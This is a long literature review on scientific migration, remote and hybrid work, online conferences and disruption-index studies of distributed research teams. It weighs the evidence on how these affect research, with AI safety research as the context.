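Economists have become much less sure that this "brain drain" makes the home country worse off. Gibson and McKenzie (2011), in *Eight Questions about Brain Drain*, call the phrase loaded and say it is far from clear that a serious loss occurs in practice. Emigrants often more than double their incomes and send some of the money home, where it may pay for schooling. Some return with skills they could not have learned at home. People also study because it gives them a chance to leave. When the United States expanded visas for foreign nurses in the early 2000s, so many Filipinos trained in nursing that nine new nurses qualified for each additional one who left.

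That example is encouraging but may not carry over to research. Private colleges in the Philippines could open more nursing courses within a few years. A university with two people able to supervise doctorates in machine learning can't expand that quickly, especially if one of them has just emigrated. Batista and colleagues accept that scientific innovation can suffer in the short term, and that much of the evidence comes from India, the Philippines and Mexico. IZA World of Labor's *The brain drain from developing countries* likewise finds benefits mainly for a limited number of large, middle-income countries.

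Agrawal, Kapur and colleagues (2011), in *Brain drain or brain bank?*, studied what happens to knowledge. Emigrants can act as a "brain bank" by learning things abroad and passing them on to inventors at home. To see when this makes up for their absence, let *N* be the number of Indian inventors, of whom *D* live abroad. An inventor in India learns something from an unconnected foreigner with probability *f*, from another inventor in India with probability *f*(1 + *c*), and from an Indian abroad with probability *f*(1 + *d*). If *N* is large, and leaving aside what they learn from foreigners, the total knowledge that reaches inventors in India is roughly

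*K* = *f*(*N* − *D*)[(*N* − *D*)(1 + *c*) + *D*(1 + *d*)]

When an inventor emigrates, colleagues at home lose a local source of knowledge, and the country also loses what the emigrant would have learned from them. Letters, visits and calls from abroad can make up for only the first loss. The first departures therefore increase *K* only if 1 + *d* is greater than 2(1 + *c*), meaning that an emigrant has to be more than twice as useful to each inventor at home as a colleague in the same country. This condition is even harder to meet when the sum includes knowledge from foreigners, because the emigrant no longer brings that knowledge into India either.

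Agrawal and colleagues used patent citations to estimate these links, identifying Indian inventors by surname. On average, emigration reduced the knowledge available in India. But knowledge from emigrants was especially valuable for the most highly cited Indian inventions. A country that cares mainly about a few breakthroughs might therefore want more of its inventors abroad than one that cares about ordinary patents. Patent data leave out a lot, though, including most of the copying and adapting of foreign technology that matters more for growth in a poor country.

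The Fulbright rule involves the same trade-off. Adjusting for their publications as students, returning graduates produced more than twice as many papers with an author in their home country, and 65% more with authors in both that country and the United States. Some of that collaboration might never have happened if they had stayed in America. But the rule also makes scientists from poor countries less productive, and they cannot opt out once they have accepted the money.

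Remote work seems better for the home country than emigration, since the researcher stays, pays taxes there and keeps foreign colleagues. How much the country gains depends on what the researcher does. Someone in Accra who works full-time on a Californian laboratory's problems and never visits a local university may spread little more knowledge in Ghana than an emigrant would. None of these studies covers that case.

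### AI researchers who move and those who stay

AI researchers have been among the most mobile scientists, but a smaller share of them now work abroad. The *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, published in 2024 by MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute, covers researchers with papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. It treats the country of their first degree as their country of origin. By that measure, 55% worked abroad in 2019 and 42% in 2022. Over the same period, the share with first degrees from China rose from 29% to 47%, and the share working there rose from 11% to 28%. The share working in the United States fell from 59% to 42%. Almost all the researchers who had studied in India were abroad in 2019, but by 2022 about a fifth worked in India.

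Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* suggests that the change has continued. It reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. Visa rules and better jobs elsewhere are both possible reasons, but these figures can't separate their effects. They also don't show whether the people who now stay at home do better or worse work than they would have done in America.

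In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, looked up the careers of about 200 researchers named on papers by DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models had just caught up with much of the American industry. More than half had never left China to study or work, and only about a quarter had ever been affiliated with an American institution. The World Bank classed China as an upper-middle-income country, so DeepSeek is one example of people from outside the rich world doing leading research without emigrating.

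DeepSeek's example is much less encouraging for a researcher in a country with no such company. DeepSeek had thousands of advanced processors, a rich parent firm and a supply of graduates from some of the world's strongest engineering departments. Its staff work together in offices in Hangzhou and Beijing, and they did not have to move abroad because a hub had developed in China.

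## What the pandemic showed about remote work (2020–2026)

Yang, Holtz and colleagues report in *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers* that no more than 5% of Americans worked from home more than three days a week before 2020. By April 2020, as many as 37% were working from home full-time. This made 2020 a much better test of remote work than anything before it, because almost everyone who could work from home had to once the offices closed. Employers had previously let only certain people work from home, and those people may have been unusually reliable or had jobs that needed little discussion.

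The pandemic was a poor test of remote work in other ways too. People were frightened, schools were shut, and companies had almost no time to prepare. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Andrews, 2022) quotes Jonathan Levav, a Stanford business school professor, complaining that nobody had a chance to think about how to do remote work properly. An engineer who wrote less code that spring may have been looking after a child. The best studies therefore compare two groups that both lived through the pandemic, only one of which lost in-person contact with colleagues.

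### Contacts outside the group

Microsoft had a comparison group because 18% of its employees already worked remotely before the pandemic. Yang and colleagues used records of emails, messages, calls and meetings, but not their content, for more than 61,000 people, most of the company's American staff. They assumed that the pandemic caused any change among those who already worked from home, and subtracted it from the change among those who had just left the office.

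Suppose newly remote staff go from 10 hours of meetings a week to 12, while those who were already remote go from 10 to 12.5. Both groups spend more time in meetings, but the effect of remote work is the difference between the two increases, 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 hours, or a fall of 5%. Yang and colleagues found a fall of about 5% in meeting and call hours, so the pandemic, rather than remote work, seems to have increased the time people spent in meetings. The method fails if the pandemic affected the two groups differently, for example because the experienced home workers already had a quiet room and a routine.

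Remote work cut the share of collaboration time that people spent with other groups by about a quarter. Employees made more connections within their own groups, took on fewer new collaborators and dropped fewer old ones. Much of this happened because their colleagues were working remotely, whether or not they were doing so themselves. *When everyone works remotely, communication and collaboration suffer, study finds* (University of California, Berkeley, 2021) notes that having teammates together in the office improves the flow of information even for those at home. A single remote researcher whose teammates share an office may therefore lose less than these figures suggest.

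The closest equivalent for scientists comes from MIT. In *The effect of co-location on human communication networks*, Carmody, Mazzarello and colleagues (2022) tracked the emails of 2,834 faculty members and postdoctoral researchers for 18 months from December 2019. They studied weak ties, defined as links between two people who have no other correspondent in common. Sociologists think these ties matter because they bring people news that their close colleagues don't have.

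When the campus closed in March 2020, the number of new weak ties formed each weekday fell by 38.7%, while the total number in use fell by only 6.2%. By July 2021 the researchers had lost about 5,100 weak ties, or 1.8 each, compared with a forecast based on their weekend email. The number of links between different research units hardly changed. So people mostly kept their existing networks but updated them more slowly.

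New ties were lost mainly between people in different laboratories within 150 metres of each other. Carmody and colleagues found no significant change between people whose offices were further apart, who presumably had seldom met by chance before the pandemic. This fits Catalini's finding in Paris that sharing a building leads to new collaborations. When MIT reopened in September 2021, many laboratories allowed people in for at most three days a week, and some of the missing ties returned. Carmody and colleagues did not measure whether MIT made fewer discoveries because of the loss.

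### Ideas from pairs on video

Levav and Melanie Brucks of Columbia Business School began an experiment on video calls before the pandemic, so fear and closed schools can't explain its result. They paired 602 people at random, either in the same room or by video. According to Axios' *The cost of Zoom* (2022), each pair had five minutes to think of creative uses for a Frisbee or bubble wrap, then one minute to pick the best. Pairs in the same room produced 15% to 20% more ideas than pairs on video.

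The result was much the same with 1,490 engineers at a telecommunications company, who had more reason to try hard because their ideas could become products. Those who met in person had about 15% more ideas, and their ideas were more original. Brucks and Levav excluded the company's engineers in Poland, who met in a hotel conference room and, according to Medical Xpress (2022), were too distracted by the coffee and cookies to follow the instructions.

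Pairs on video were at least as good as pairs meeting in person at choosing among their ideas. In the company experiment, the ideas that pairs submitted were as good by video as in person, according to Scientific American's *Brainstorming on Zoom Hampers Creativity*. But Brian Uzzi, who reviewed the paper before publication, told the magazine that skill in choosing is useful only to people with strong options. He may be right about a research group that plans to test a dozen ideas over a year, though the experiment doesn't cover that case, since each pair worked together only briefly and submitted one idea.

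Brucks and Levav think people on video have fewer ideas because they keep their eyes on the screen. Their eye-tracking showed that pairs in the same room looked around more, and people who remembered more of the odd objects there, such as a bowl of lemons, also had more ideas. If they are right, the problem is easy to fix. Brucks suggests turning the camera off while thinking of ideas, though her only evidence that this works is her students' impressions. Remote and in-person pairs trusted each other equally.

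### What juniors gain and seniors give up

*The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026) is the most useful workplace study for a field that trains many beginners. It covers software engineers at a large American online retailer from 2019 to 2024. Colleagues had to review and comment on an engineer's changes before they could go into the company's code. The study uses 174,014 of these comments, on the work of 1,055 engineers, to measure how much help each engineer received.

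Before the pandemic, some teams at the headquarters sat together in one building, while others were split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart. Which kind of team people joined often depended on where there was a free desk. The pandemic affected both kinds of team, but only the single-building teams lost daily contact when the offices closed. Their engineers had received 23.9% more comments than those on split teams, and this gap shrank to 7.1% after the closure. Emanuel and colleagues followed the same individuals over time and estimated that the loss of proximity reduced feedback by 18.3%, or about one and a half comments per program. Comments from people outside the team showed no such change, which is good evidence that the engineers' projects hadn't just become easier to review.

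Engineers who could talk in person also wrote to each other more, asked more follow-up questions online, and consulted a wider range of people. Being a ten-minute walk from teammates reduced feedback as much as being several states away, so working in the same city as one's team seems to help little if the team sits in another building.

Having one colleague elsewhere could reduce communication among the rest of the team. Most teams met by video if even one member couldn't attend in person, and engineers who sat in the same building exchanged 14.5% fewer comments when one teammate was elsewhere. In 16 of the firm's teams, everyone sat together until a new hire had to sit in another building, after which the original members commented less on each other's work. That last estimate is rough, but the pattern is a problem for a laboratory that wants to add one remote researcher to a team in an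 office. The laboratory could avoid some of the damage by letting those in the office keep talking in person, outside the video meeting.

The extra help went mainly to new or young engineers. It came from experienced colleagues, who wrote less code of their own when they sat with their teams. The table compares engineers on teams that sat together with similar engineers on separated teams. The figures for comments and code output are from around the 2020 closures. Those for deleted files, a sign of poor or misdirected code, are from after the firm asked staff to come in three days a week.

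| Difference when the team sits together | Newer engineers | Experienced engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Comments received per program | About 2 more | No clear difference for those aged 29 or over |
| Share of added files that someone later deletes | 5.5 points lower, just short of significance | Little difference |
| Programs written per month | No clear difference | 0.76 fewer |

Sitting near teammates had greatly reduced experienced engineers' output. When the offices closed, those who had sat together began writing 0.58 more programs a month in the main code than similar colleagues on split teams, a large difference given that the average engineer wrote only about two. One senior engineer, told of the results, called them "a punch in the gut". She had felt more productive at home, and had worried that this was because she was mentoring less.

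Junior engineers seem to have kept what they learned from sitting with their teams. During the office closure, when everyone worked from home and received about the same amount of feedback, engineers who had previously sat with their teams introduced fewer bugs than others of similar age and experience. Those in this group who were still fairly new also wrote more code.

Suppose a senior gives up *L* programs a month for *T* months to train *n* juniors, and each of them then writes *g* more programs a month for *M* months. Leaving aside quality, the training pays for itself only if

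*ngM* > *LT*

With *L* at 0.58 and *T* at a year, the team loses about seven programs. If it has one junior, who then writes 0.3 more programs a month (a made-up figure), it needs almost two years to recover the loss. The employer recovers nothing more after the junior leaves, and the retailer's best-trained juniors did leave. While the offices were closed, 1.2% of engineers from the single-building teams left for better jobs elsewhere each month, compared with 0.9% from split teams.

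A research field keeps the benefit of training when somebody changes employer, so funders who care about AI safety as a whole should value training more than any single laboratory would. But training takes supervisors' time, and MATS Research found that the field was short of people able to supervise. "Experienced" at this firm could also mean as little as sixteen months there, so the tradeoff may be quite different for a professor and a doctoral student.

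Women lost more from separation than men did. The feedback they received fell by 38.9%, compared with 13.1% for men, partly because they asked fewer people for help once they couldn't do it in person. This finding and the BITNET studies, in which email helped women scientists most, can both be true because the baselines differ. The BITNET studies compared email with having little contact at all, while the retailer's engineers lost in-person contact, which was better than email.

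While its offices were closed, the firm also hired a smaller share of young engineers. Fewer than a third of its new engineers were under 29, compared with more than half before the closures and after the offices reopened. If safety organisations do the same, remote jobs will go mostly to people who have already trained elsewhere, and a beginner in a country with no such organisation will be no better off.

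Emanuel and colleagues think this has happened across the United States. Between 2017–2019 and 2022–2024, unemployment among graduates under 29 rose by 0.88 percentage points in occupations that people can do from home, while it fell slightly for older graduates in the same occupations. They calculate that remote work could explain 64% of the rise in unemployment among all young graduates. This is much weaker evidence than the comparison inside the firm. They accounted for each occupation's exposure to generative AI, but other events, such as the job cuts at technology companies after 2021, may have affected young people in the same occupations.

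### Two versions of hybrid work

Most people who now work from home do so for only part of the week. *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2024) analyses the best test of this arrangement, a randomised trial at the Chinese travel company Trip.com. For six months from August 2021, the company let 1,612 engineers, marketers and finance staff work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays if they were born on an odd day of the month. The rest had to come in all week. COVID was so rare in Shanghai at the time that staff didn't wear masks, which makes this a cleaner test than anything from 2020.

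Over those months, 7.2% of the office group left the company, compared with 4.8% of the hybrid group, a rate one third lower. Among women, the hybrid group's rate was less than half the office group's. The two groups' performance reviews over the next two years were so similar that Bloom and colleagues could rule out an average difference of half a letter grade. They could also rule out a 10% difference in the amount of code the engineers wrote. Managers had expected hybrid work to cut productivity by 2.6%, but after the trial they thought it had raised productivity by 1%.

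The trial is consistent with the results from the retailer, because Trip.com excluded interns and new staff on probation, on the grounds that they needed to learn on site. Its participants were mostly in their mid-thirties and had been at the company for over six years, while the retailer's engineers were 29 on average and had been there for less than a year and a half. Many of those allowed to work from home also used only one of their two days. Because birthdays decided who could stay at home, most teams probably included people from both groups. If one person's absence makes the whole team communicate less, it would have hurt the office group too, and the comparison would not have shown that harm. Bloom and colleagues are not sure that their results would hold for people who come in once a week or less.

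A larger study, at the Indian IT company HCL, found more cause for concern. HCL staff suggest improvements through an online portal, and managers and sometimes clients judge them. *Employee innovation during office work, work from home and hybrid work* (Gibbs, Mengel and Siemroth, 2024) tracked suggestions from more than 48,000 employees as the company moved from office to home and then to a hybrid arrangement. Employees working from home suggested as many ideas as before, but in the hybrid period the number fell by 22%, from 0.009 per person a month to 0.007.

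Ideas from home may have been of lower quality. Clients were 18 percentage points less likely to rate them highly, but this difference appeared or disappeared depending on which months Gibbs and colleagues included. They found no clear change in quality under hybrid work.

Gibbs and colleagues suggest that a mixture of home and office was worse than either because staff could find each other easily when everyone was in the office or everyone was online, but not when each person chose their own days. The fall was larger in teams whose members differed more in how often they came in. Trip.com, by contrast, gave its whole hybrid group the same two days at home, so they could expect to see each other on the other three. A safety organisation with a part-time office would do well to fix the days, as Trip.com did.

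The HCL figures need more caution than the Trip.com ones. All staff changed their arrangements at the same time, so there was no comparison group, and anything else that changed in those months could have reduced the number of ideas. The size of the fall also depends heavily on the assumed trend. In the model that allows for a steady trend over time, the fall is 0.006 ideas per employee per month, which is about two thirds of the original level instead of 22%. The average employee also made only one suggestion in nine years, so the study measures something very unlike a researcher's daily work.

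### From offices to research groups

The retailer's engineers are probably the most similar of these workers to people who write code for AI safety experiments. Both submit work to colleagues who may explain what is wrong with it. But the comments studied date from 2019 and 2020, and a junior today can ask an AI system many of the same questions. That may have made distance matter less, at least for advice about code. AI is less likely to help juniors judge which experiment to run.

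The workplace studies also measure comments, contacts, grades and suggestions, but not discoveries. Researchers have had to use papers and patents to study those.

Most people sent home in 2020 already knew their colleagues and shared an employer and usually a time zone with them. Many still lived near the office. A researcher in Nairobi who joins a team in London has to build those relationships from nothing, so the pandemic studies may understate the difficulty of working remotely across countries. But an organisation that has planned to work remotely for years should do better than one that had to improvise in a week.

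Somebody who can't get a visa may have to choose between a remote job and no job in the field. A junior programmer who receives 18% fewer comments from a distance is still much better off than one who receives none. These studies therefore support seating beginners next to their supervisors where possible, but they are a poor reason to turn away those who can't come.

### Conferences without travel

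When conferences moved online in 2020, attendance often rose sharply. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference, had 2,528 participants from 50 countries in New Orleans in 2019. The online conference a year later had 4,583 participants from 89 countries. *Virtual conferences raise standards for accessibility and interactions* (Sarabipour, 2020) reports similar increases in many fields. Attendance at the American Society for Nutrition's conference, for example, rose from 3,157 to more than 30,000.

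Many of these meetings were free or much cheaper than usual, so the figures don't separate the effect of the lower price from the effect of not having to travel. However, *Integration of virtual platforms for enhanced conference experience* reports that more than a third of survey respondents at a 2021 conference on placebo research could take part only because it was online.

Higher attendance online did not always bring a broader mix of people. A conference on animal behaviour attracted more students and more senior academics when it went online, but *Moving academic conferences online* found that their proportions stayed the same. An annual conference on agriculture, nutrition and health had already been meeting in countries such as Ethiopia and Nepal. When it went online, its attendance rose from fewer than 400 people to 914. More people joined from poorer countries, but the increase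 from richer countries was larger. *Can virtual events achieve co-benefits for climate, participation, and satisfaction?* shows that low- and lower-middle-income countries supplied only 47% of participants, down from between 58% and 75% in earlier years.

How much an online conference widens attendance depends on where it would otherwise be held. *Moving conferences online* reports that an online conference in 2020 drew more researchers from lower-income countries than a similar one held in a rich country, but about as many as one held in an upper-middle-income country. Organisers who want these researchers to attend can put the meeting online or hold it somewhere they can reach, though only the second option lets them meet people in person.

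Online conferences were worst at helping people meet. *The pandemic and changes in early career researchers' career prospects* found that 67.5% of the early-career researchers surveyed thought the pandemic had harmed their ability to network. It had damaged existing collaborations less than the search for new ones, and the youngest researchers felt the harm most. A gravitational wave physicist quoted in *Scientific conferences, socialization, and the Covid-19 pandemic* said that at a conference one could arrange a new collaboration in ten minutes and see at once who was really interested, whereas by email everybody says they would love to take part and may not mean it.

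Organisers can make up for some of this. Emma Zajdela, Daniel Abrams and their colleagues studied Scialog, a conference series that puts scientists into small discussion groups and invites them to form teams. Northwestern University's *Are conferences worth the time and money?* (2022) reports their early finding that people who had shared an assigned session were more likely to collaborate, both online and in person. The researchers later compared more than 12,000 pairs of participants over six years. Northwestern Engineering's *Study Reveals Why In-Person Conferences Still Matter in a Virtual World* (2025) reports that assigned sessions mattered more for new teams online, while informal contact mattered more in person. People who met in person also got to know a larger share of the other participants.

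This agrees with the Harvard experiment, in which 90 minutes in an assigned room led to more joint grant applications. An online conference that only streams talks will probably produce few collaborations, but one that puts people into small groups may produce a fair number. The organisers then have to guess who should meet, which is hard if the most valuable partner works in a field they haven't considered.

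Some scientists have tried a compromise in which people gather at sites near home and the sites connect online. A 2024 conference on microbial ecology worked this way, and people at the local sites valued the informal conversation and cosy atmosphere. But *MEEhubs2024* reports that some of them made few new contacts because they already knew many of the people there. People who joined alone online had fewer scientific discussions, and some felt like second-class participants.

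## Whether remote teams make fewer breakthroughs (2022–2026)

To compare the discoveries of remote and on-site teams, researchers need a way to score millions of papers. Citation counts are the obvious choice, but a useful refinement can collect as many citations as a new idea. The two largest studies of remote research teams therefore use the disruption index, which is high when later researchers cite a paper without also citing the work it built on:

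*D* = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

Here *a* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *b* is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and *c* is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. The score runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose 60 later papers cite a paper but none of its references, 20 cite both the paper and its references, and 120 cite only its references. Then *D* = (60 − 20)/(60 + 20 + 120) = 0.2. If the 60 and the 20 were swapped, *D* would be −0.2, although the paper would still have 80 citations.

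Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96. The 2001 paper on the human genome scores −0.017, which puts it in the bottom 6%. The genome paper is widely considered important, and its low score means only that later researchers used it alongside earlier work.

### Remote and on-site papers by the same people

*Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2023) analysed 20 million journal articles published since 1960 and 4 million patent applications filed since 1976. It defines a team as remote if its members work in two or more cities, and a paper as disruptive if more later papers cite it without citing its references than cite both (*D* > 0). As the distance between co-authors rose from zero to more than 600 kilometres, the share of disruptive papers fell from 28% to 22%, and that of disruptive patents from 67% to 55%.

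With a full set of controls, the figure fell only from 20.4% to 19.5% for papers and from 58.2% to 56.5% for patents. These smaller drops matter more because remote teams differ from on-site teams in other ways that are linked to lower scores at any distance. For example, remote teams tend to be larger, and more of their papers are recent. The next table shows how the gap between remote and on-site papers shrinks as Lin and colleagues add controls.

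| Controls, each added to those above | Remote papers less likely to be disruptive by |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8 points |
| Team size | 3.8 points |
| Published before or after 2000 | 2.6 points |
| Field | 2.6 points |
| The individual author | 1.5 points |
| Career age, mix of disciplines, overlap between co-authors' networks | 0.9 points |

Controlling for the author means comparing papers that the same person wrote with people in their own city and with people elsewhere.

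The choice of figure matters a lot to a field deciding whether to require in-person work. Suppose the field would otherwise be fully remote, and a share *e* of its researchers can't come. Requiring in-person work produces more disruptive papers only if (1 − *e*) × 20.4 is greater than 19.5, so *e* must be below about 4%. With the uncontrolled figures, the limit would be 21%. Both limits assume that everyone writes the same number of papers and that distance causes the whole gap.

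Even the smaller gap may be only partly due to distance. The only control for a paper's date is whether it came out after 2000, and scores may have fallen within each period while collaborations grew more distant. But controlling for team size could hide some of the harm distance does, if working remotely leads people to form larger teams and larger teams are less disruptive.

Working across time zones may make breakthroughs even less likely. Without controlling for other factors, 28% of papers by local teams were disruptive, compared with 24% for teams spread over several cities in one time zone and 22% for teams in different time zones.

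However, papers by more distant co-authors received more citations in their first five years, so a funder who judged teams by citations would conclude that distance helps.

### Who conceives the research

Some journals publish a statement of what each author did. Lin and colleagues collected 89,575 of these from *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and *PLOS ONE* and found 21,373 scientists who had worked in both on-site and remote teams. The table gives the share of papers in which these scientists did each task.

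| Task | On-site papers | Remote papers |
|---|---|---|
| Conceiving the research | 63% | 51% |
| Writing the paper | 60% | 49% |
| Analysing data | 58% | 50% |
| Performing experiments | 42% | 43% |

The raw 12-point gap in conceiving research again overstates the difference. In a team of eight, each person is less likely to have helped conceive the project than in a team of three. After Lin and colleagues controlled for team size, field, period and author, the gap fell to about 5 points.

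The type of task may also determine whether people collaborate remotely. For example, a biologist might ask a distant laboratory to image a protein because it has the right microscope. Moving the laboratory's staff to the biologist's city wouldn't give them a role in conceiving the project.

Comparing the same two people working together on site and at a distance partly deals with this. Among 15,294 such pairs, the chance that both helped conceive the research was 33.5% on site and 28.3% at a distance. With controls, the difference was 2 points. That is still a loss, consistent with the laboratory experiments in which pairs on video had fewer ideas than pairs in one room, but it is much smaller than the headline figure of 12 points.

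The loss fell mostly on junior researchers. In on-site teams, two co-authors had about a 34% chance of conceiving the research together, however much their citation counts differed. In remote teams, the chance was 33% if their counts were similar, but 23% if one had ten thousand times as many citations as the other. Two established researchers in different cities therefore seem to lose almost nothing, while a beginner working with a distant professor seems more likely to be left with the technical work.

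Lin and colleagues conclude that on-site teams are an "escalator" for new talent, but note that on-site pairs may include more students working with their own advisers, who are supposed to involve them in choosing the problem. If that explains the pattern, a remote programme that gives each beginner a committed supervisor could avoid some of the loss, though we can't tell from the contribution statements whether it would.

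### Teams that split up

*Disrupting Science* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) defines a team as an exact set of co-authors, and follows teams that published together in more than one year to see what happened when a member moved to another institution. Its data cover nearly 13 million teams in eleven fields between 1961 and 2020, though only 13% of them published in more than one year. It counts a team's work as disruptive if its average score for the year was in the top tenth.

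When Chen and colleagues compared each team with itself, teams were on average 0.6 percentage points less likely to produce disruptive research after splitting. In the paper's introduction, they report that a team became about 2 points less likely to do so, from a base of roughly 10%, but that figure comes from comparing remote teams with different, on-site teams.

The loss was 0.9 points in the year of the split, indistinguishable from zero in the next two years, then 2.1 points in the third year and 2.7 in the fourth. The later figures are rough because few teams kept publishing for that long. Teams had not become less disruptive before they split, which is some evidence that the split itself mattered.

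Teams also get less disruptive with age, perhaps because they spend their later years working out the details of an early success. Once Chen and colleagues adjusted for the number of years in which a team had published, the average loss fell from 0.6 to 0.4 points. They did not adjust the yearly figures in this way, so some of the large loss in the third and fourth years may be due to ageing.

Splitting up also reduced teams' citations by about 6%. This may be compatible with the rise in citations with distance, which may occur only because people accept distance to work with an unusually good partner. A team that splits up keeps the same members.

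Splitting a team across locations reduced disruption in every period before 2010. In the 2010s the estimated effect was slightly positive but not clearly different from zero, and after 2015 it was clearly positive. Chen and colleagues credit better tools, such as Zoom, Google Drive and Slack, which spread during that decade.

Their direct evidence for this explanation is weaker. They estimated how the effect of a split varied with *B*, the number of broadband subscriptions per person in the team members' countries. In percentage points, the effect was roughly

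−1.0 + 1.6*B*

The loss disappears only when *B* reaches about 0.63, slightly above the highest value in the data, 0.617. Taken at face value, these figures mean that better broadband could at most remove the harm from splitting up a team.

The type of move may have mattered more. From 2010, the effect of a split was 2.8 points better when the team's average university ranking rose. Chen and colleagues suggest that the person who moved could now share a stronger department's knowledge with old colleagues. Another possible explanation is that people whose work was about to take off got the best job offers. Teams that found distance too difficult also probably stopped writing papers together, which would have removed them from the comparison and made the remaining teams look better.

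### Why the two studies disagree about recent years

Carl Benedikt Frey is an author of both papers, and both take their articles from the same database, Microsoft Academic Graph. Yet one finds that remote teams remained less disruptive after 2000 and the other that the disadvantage reversed. Their methods differ in several ways:

| | Lin and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Remote team | Members in two or more cities | Members at two or more institutions |
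| Disruptive work | *D* above zero | Average *D* in the top tenth |
| Main comparison | One author's papers with different co-authors | The same co-authors before and after a move |
| Control for date | Before or after 2000 | Every year, separately for each field |
| Recent result | 0.8 points lower after 2000 | Near zero in the 2010s, positive after 2015 |

A team from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University counts as on-site in the first study, because both universities are in Pittsburgh, but as remote in the second. Some of the remote teams in Chen and colleagues' study could therefore easily meet in person.

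The threshold for disruption also differs. A paper meets the first one if its score, *D*, is above zero. If 11 papers cite a paper but not its references, 10 cite both, and 979 cite only the references, the paper qualifies with a *D* of 0.001. Roughly a quarter of papers score above zero, so calling them all breakthroughs is generous. Remote work could reduce the number of papers slightly above zero without reducing the number in the top tenth.

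The studies cover different periods, which explains part of the disagreement. Lin and colleagues found that remote teams' disadvantage shrank from 1.3 points before 2000 to 0.8 points after, but the later figure is an average over two decades. A loss in the 2000s and a small gain in the late 2010s could produce that average.

The difference in who was studied probably matters most. Members of the teams that split up had already worked together, while many remote papers in the first study were written by people who had never shared an office. Good software may help old colleagues keep working together but do much less for strangers. If so, both results could be right, and the more encouraging one would apply to a researcher who spends a year in London and then goes home to Warsaw, but not to one who has never left Warsaw.

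The reversal also rests on papers that had at most a few years to collect citations. Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026), in *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, found that more than 60% of papers had a higher *D* ten years after publication than after five. Chen and colleagues compare papers from the same field and year, which removes the average change in *D*, but *D* may change at different rates for remote and on-site papers.

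A later study, *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact* (Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues, 2025), covers the years after 2020, but it measures citations instead of disruption. It examined 1.6 million preprints, which are papers posted online, usually before a journal accepts them. From 2021 the average distance between co-authors rose sharply. Citations in a preprint's first year rose slowly until 2020 and then began to fall, even when Venturini and colleagues left out work on COVID. They suspect that the loss of chance meetings caused the decline. But the study has no comparison group, so anything else that changed after 2020 could have caused it.

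### Missing references and longer reference lists

Both studies' findings are only as reliable as the disruption index, which has drawn heavy criticism. Much of that criticism began in response to a different claim, by Park, Leahey and Funk in 2023, that science as a whole had become less disruptive since 1945.

A paper without any recorded references automatically scores 1. If a database lost the reference list of the paper in the first example, *b* and *c* would both be zero, all 80 citations would count towards *a*, and *D* would jump from 0.2 to 1. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) found that this happened on a large scale, in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*. In a dataset derived from Microsoft Academic Graph, 8.9 million of 39.9 million papers had a perfect score, and 97% of those had no recorded references. Holst and colleagues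 looked up 100 such papers and found that 93 did cite earlier work. Without the faulty records, the long decline in disruption disappeared.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that their critics' data included millions of editorials, obituaries and books. After removing all papers without references from that dataset, they still found that average disruption fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010.

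Lost references could bias the comparison between remote and on-site teams if on-site papers are more likely to be missing theirs. This can't explain Chen and colleagues' results, because their scores have a standard deviation of only 0.047, which would be impossible if more than about 0.2% of them equalled 1. Lin and colleagues mostly report the share of papers scoring above zero, so their results can't be checked in the same way.

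A longer reference list can also lower a paper's score. Suppose the paper in the first example had also cited a review article. If 10 of the 60 papers that cite it alone also cite the review, and 800 papers cite the review but not the paper, then *a* is 50, *b* is 30 and *c* is 920. The score falls from 0.2 to 0.02, although the discovery is the same. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) argues that growth in the number of references makes newer work look less disruptive than older work.

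This could also distort comparisons between teams. In October 2026, Huang and Xie showed in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* that larger teams cite more references. When they randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of single authors, the well-known advantage of small teams in disruptiveness reversed. Their study did not examine distance. But Lin and colleagues did not control for the number of references, so remote teams might look less disruptive simply because they cite more.

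*Knowledge Independence Breeds Disruption but Limits Recognition* (Yu, Rahwan and Jia, 2025) is the best available check. It covers 9.9 million papers from a separate database, Web of Science, and controls for the number of references, team size, field and year. More distant teams were still less disruptive, which makes it less likely that faulty records or long reference lists explain the whole gap.

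However, the effect was tiny. Yu and colleagues also measured how often the works in a paper's reference list cite each other. Papers that combined unconnected works were more disruptive, and on a common scale, disruption was twelve times as strongly associated with combining such works as with distance. On-site teams also drew more on unconnected works, which explained part of their advantage. Remote teams can choose what they read, so they may be able to avoid some of the disadvantage.

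### The search for a better index

Huang and Xie proposed a replacement that scores a paper against each of its references separately and averages the results. Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied later that month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. Two of them had also written the 2023 study of remote teams, so they had an obvious interest in defending the original index, but their objection is a good one. Most reference lists contain many obscure works, which a successful paper will almost always outshine, so the new measure gives positive scores even to papers that plainly extend someone else's discovery.

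Their example is a Nobel Prize-winning paper from 1995 that reported making a Bose–Einstein condensate, an unusual state of matter, from sodium atoms soon after another group had made one from rubidium. The paper scores −0.55 on the original index and 0.61 on the new one. Of 107 Nobel papers with negative scores on the original index, 106 have positive scores on the new one. Lin, Yang and Wu also found that, among papers with equally long reference lists, larger teams still produced more work with very low scores.

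Zhou and colleagues then tested eight versions of the index, including both of these. They argued that a good version should rank prize-winning papers above ordinary ones and help identify them even when citation counts are already known. None of the eight passed both tests. On average across five sets of honoured papers, the original index ranked an honoured paper above an ordinary one 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Citation counts did so 95% of the time.

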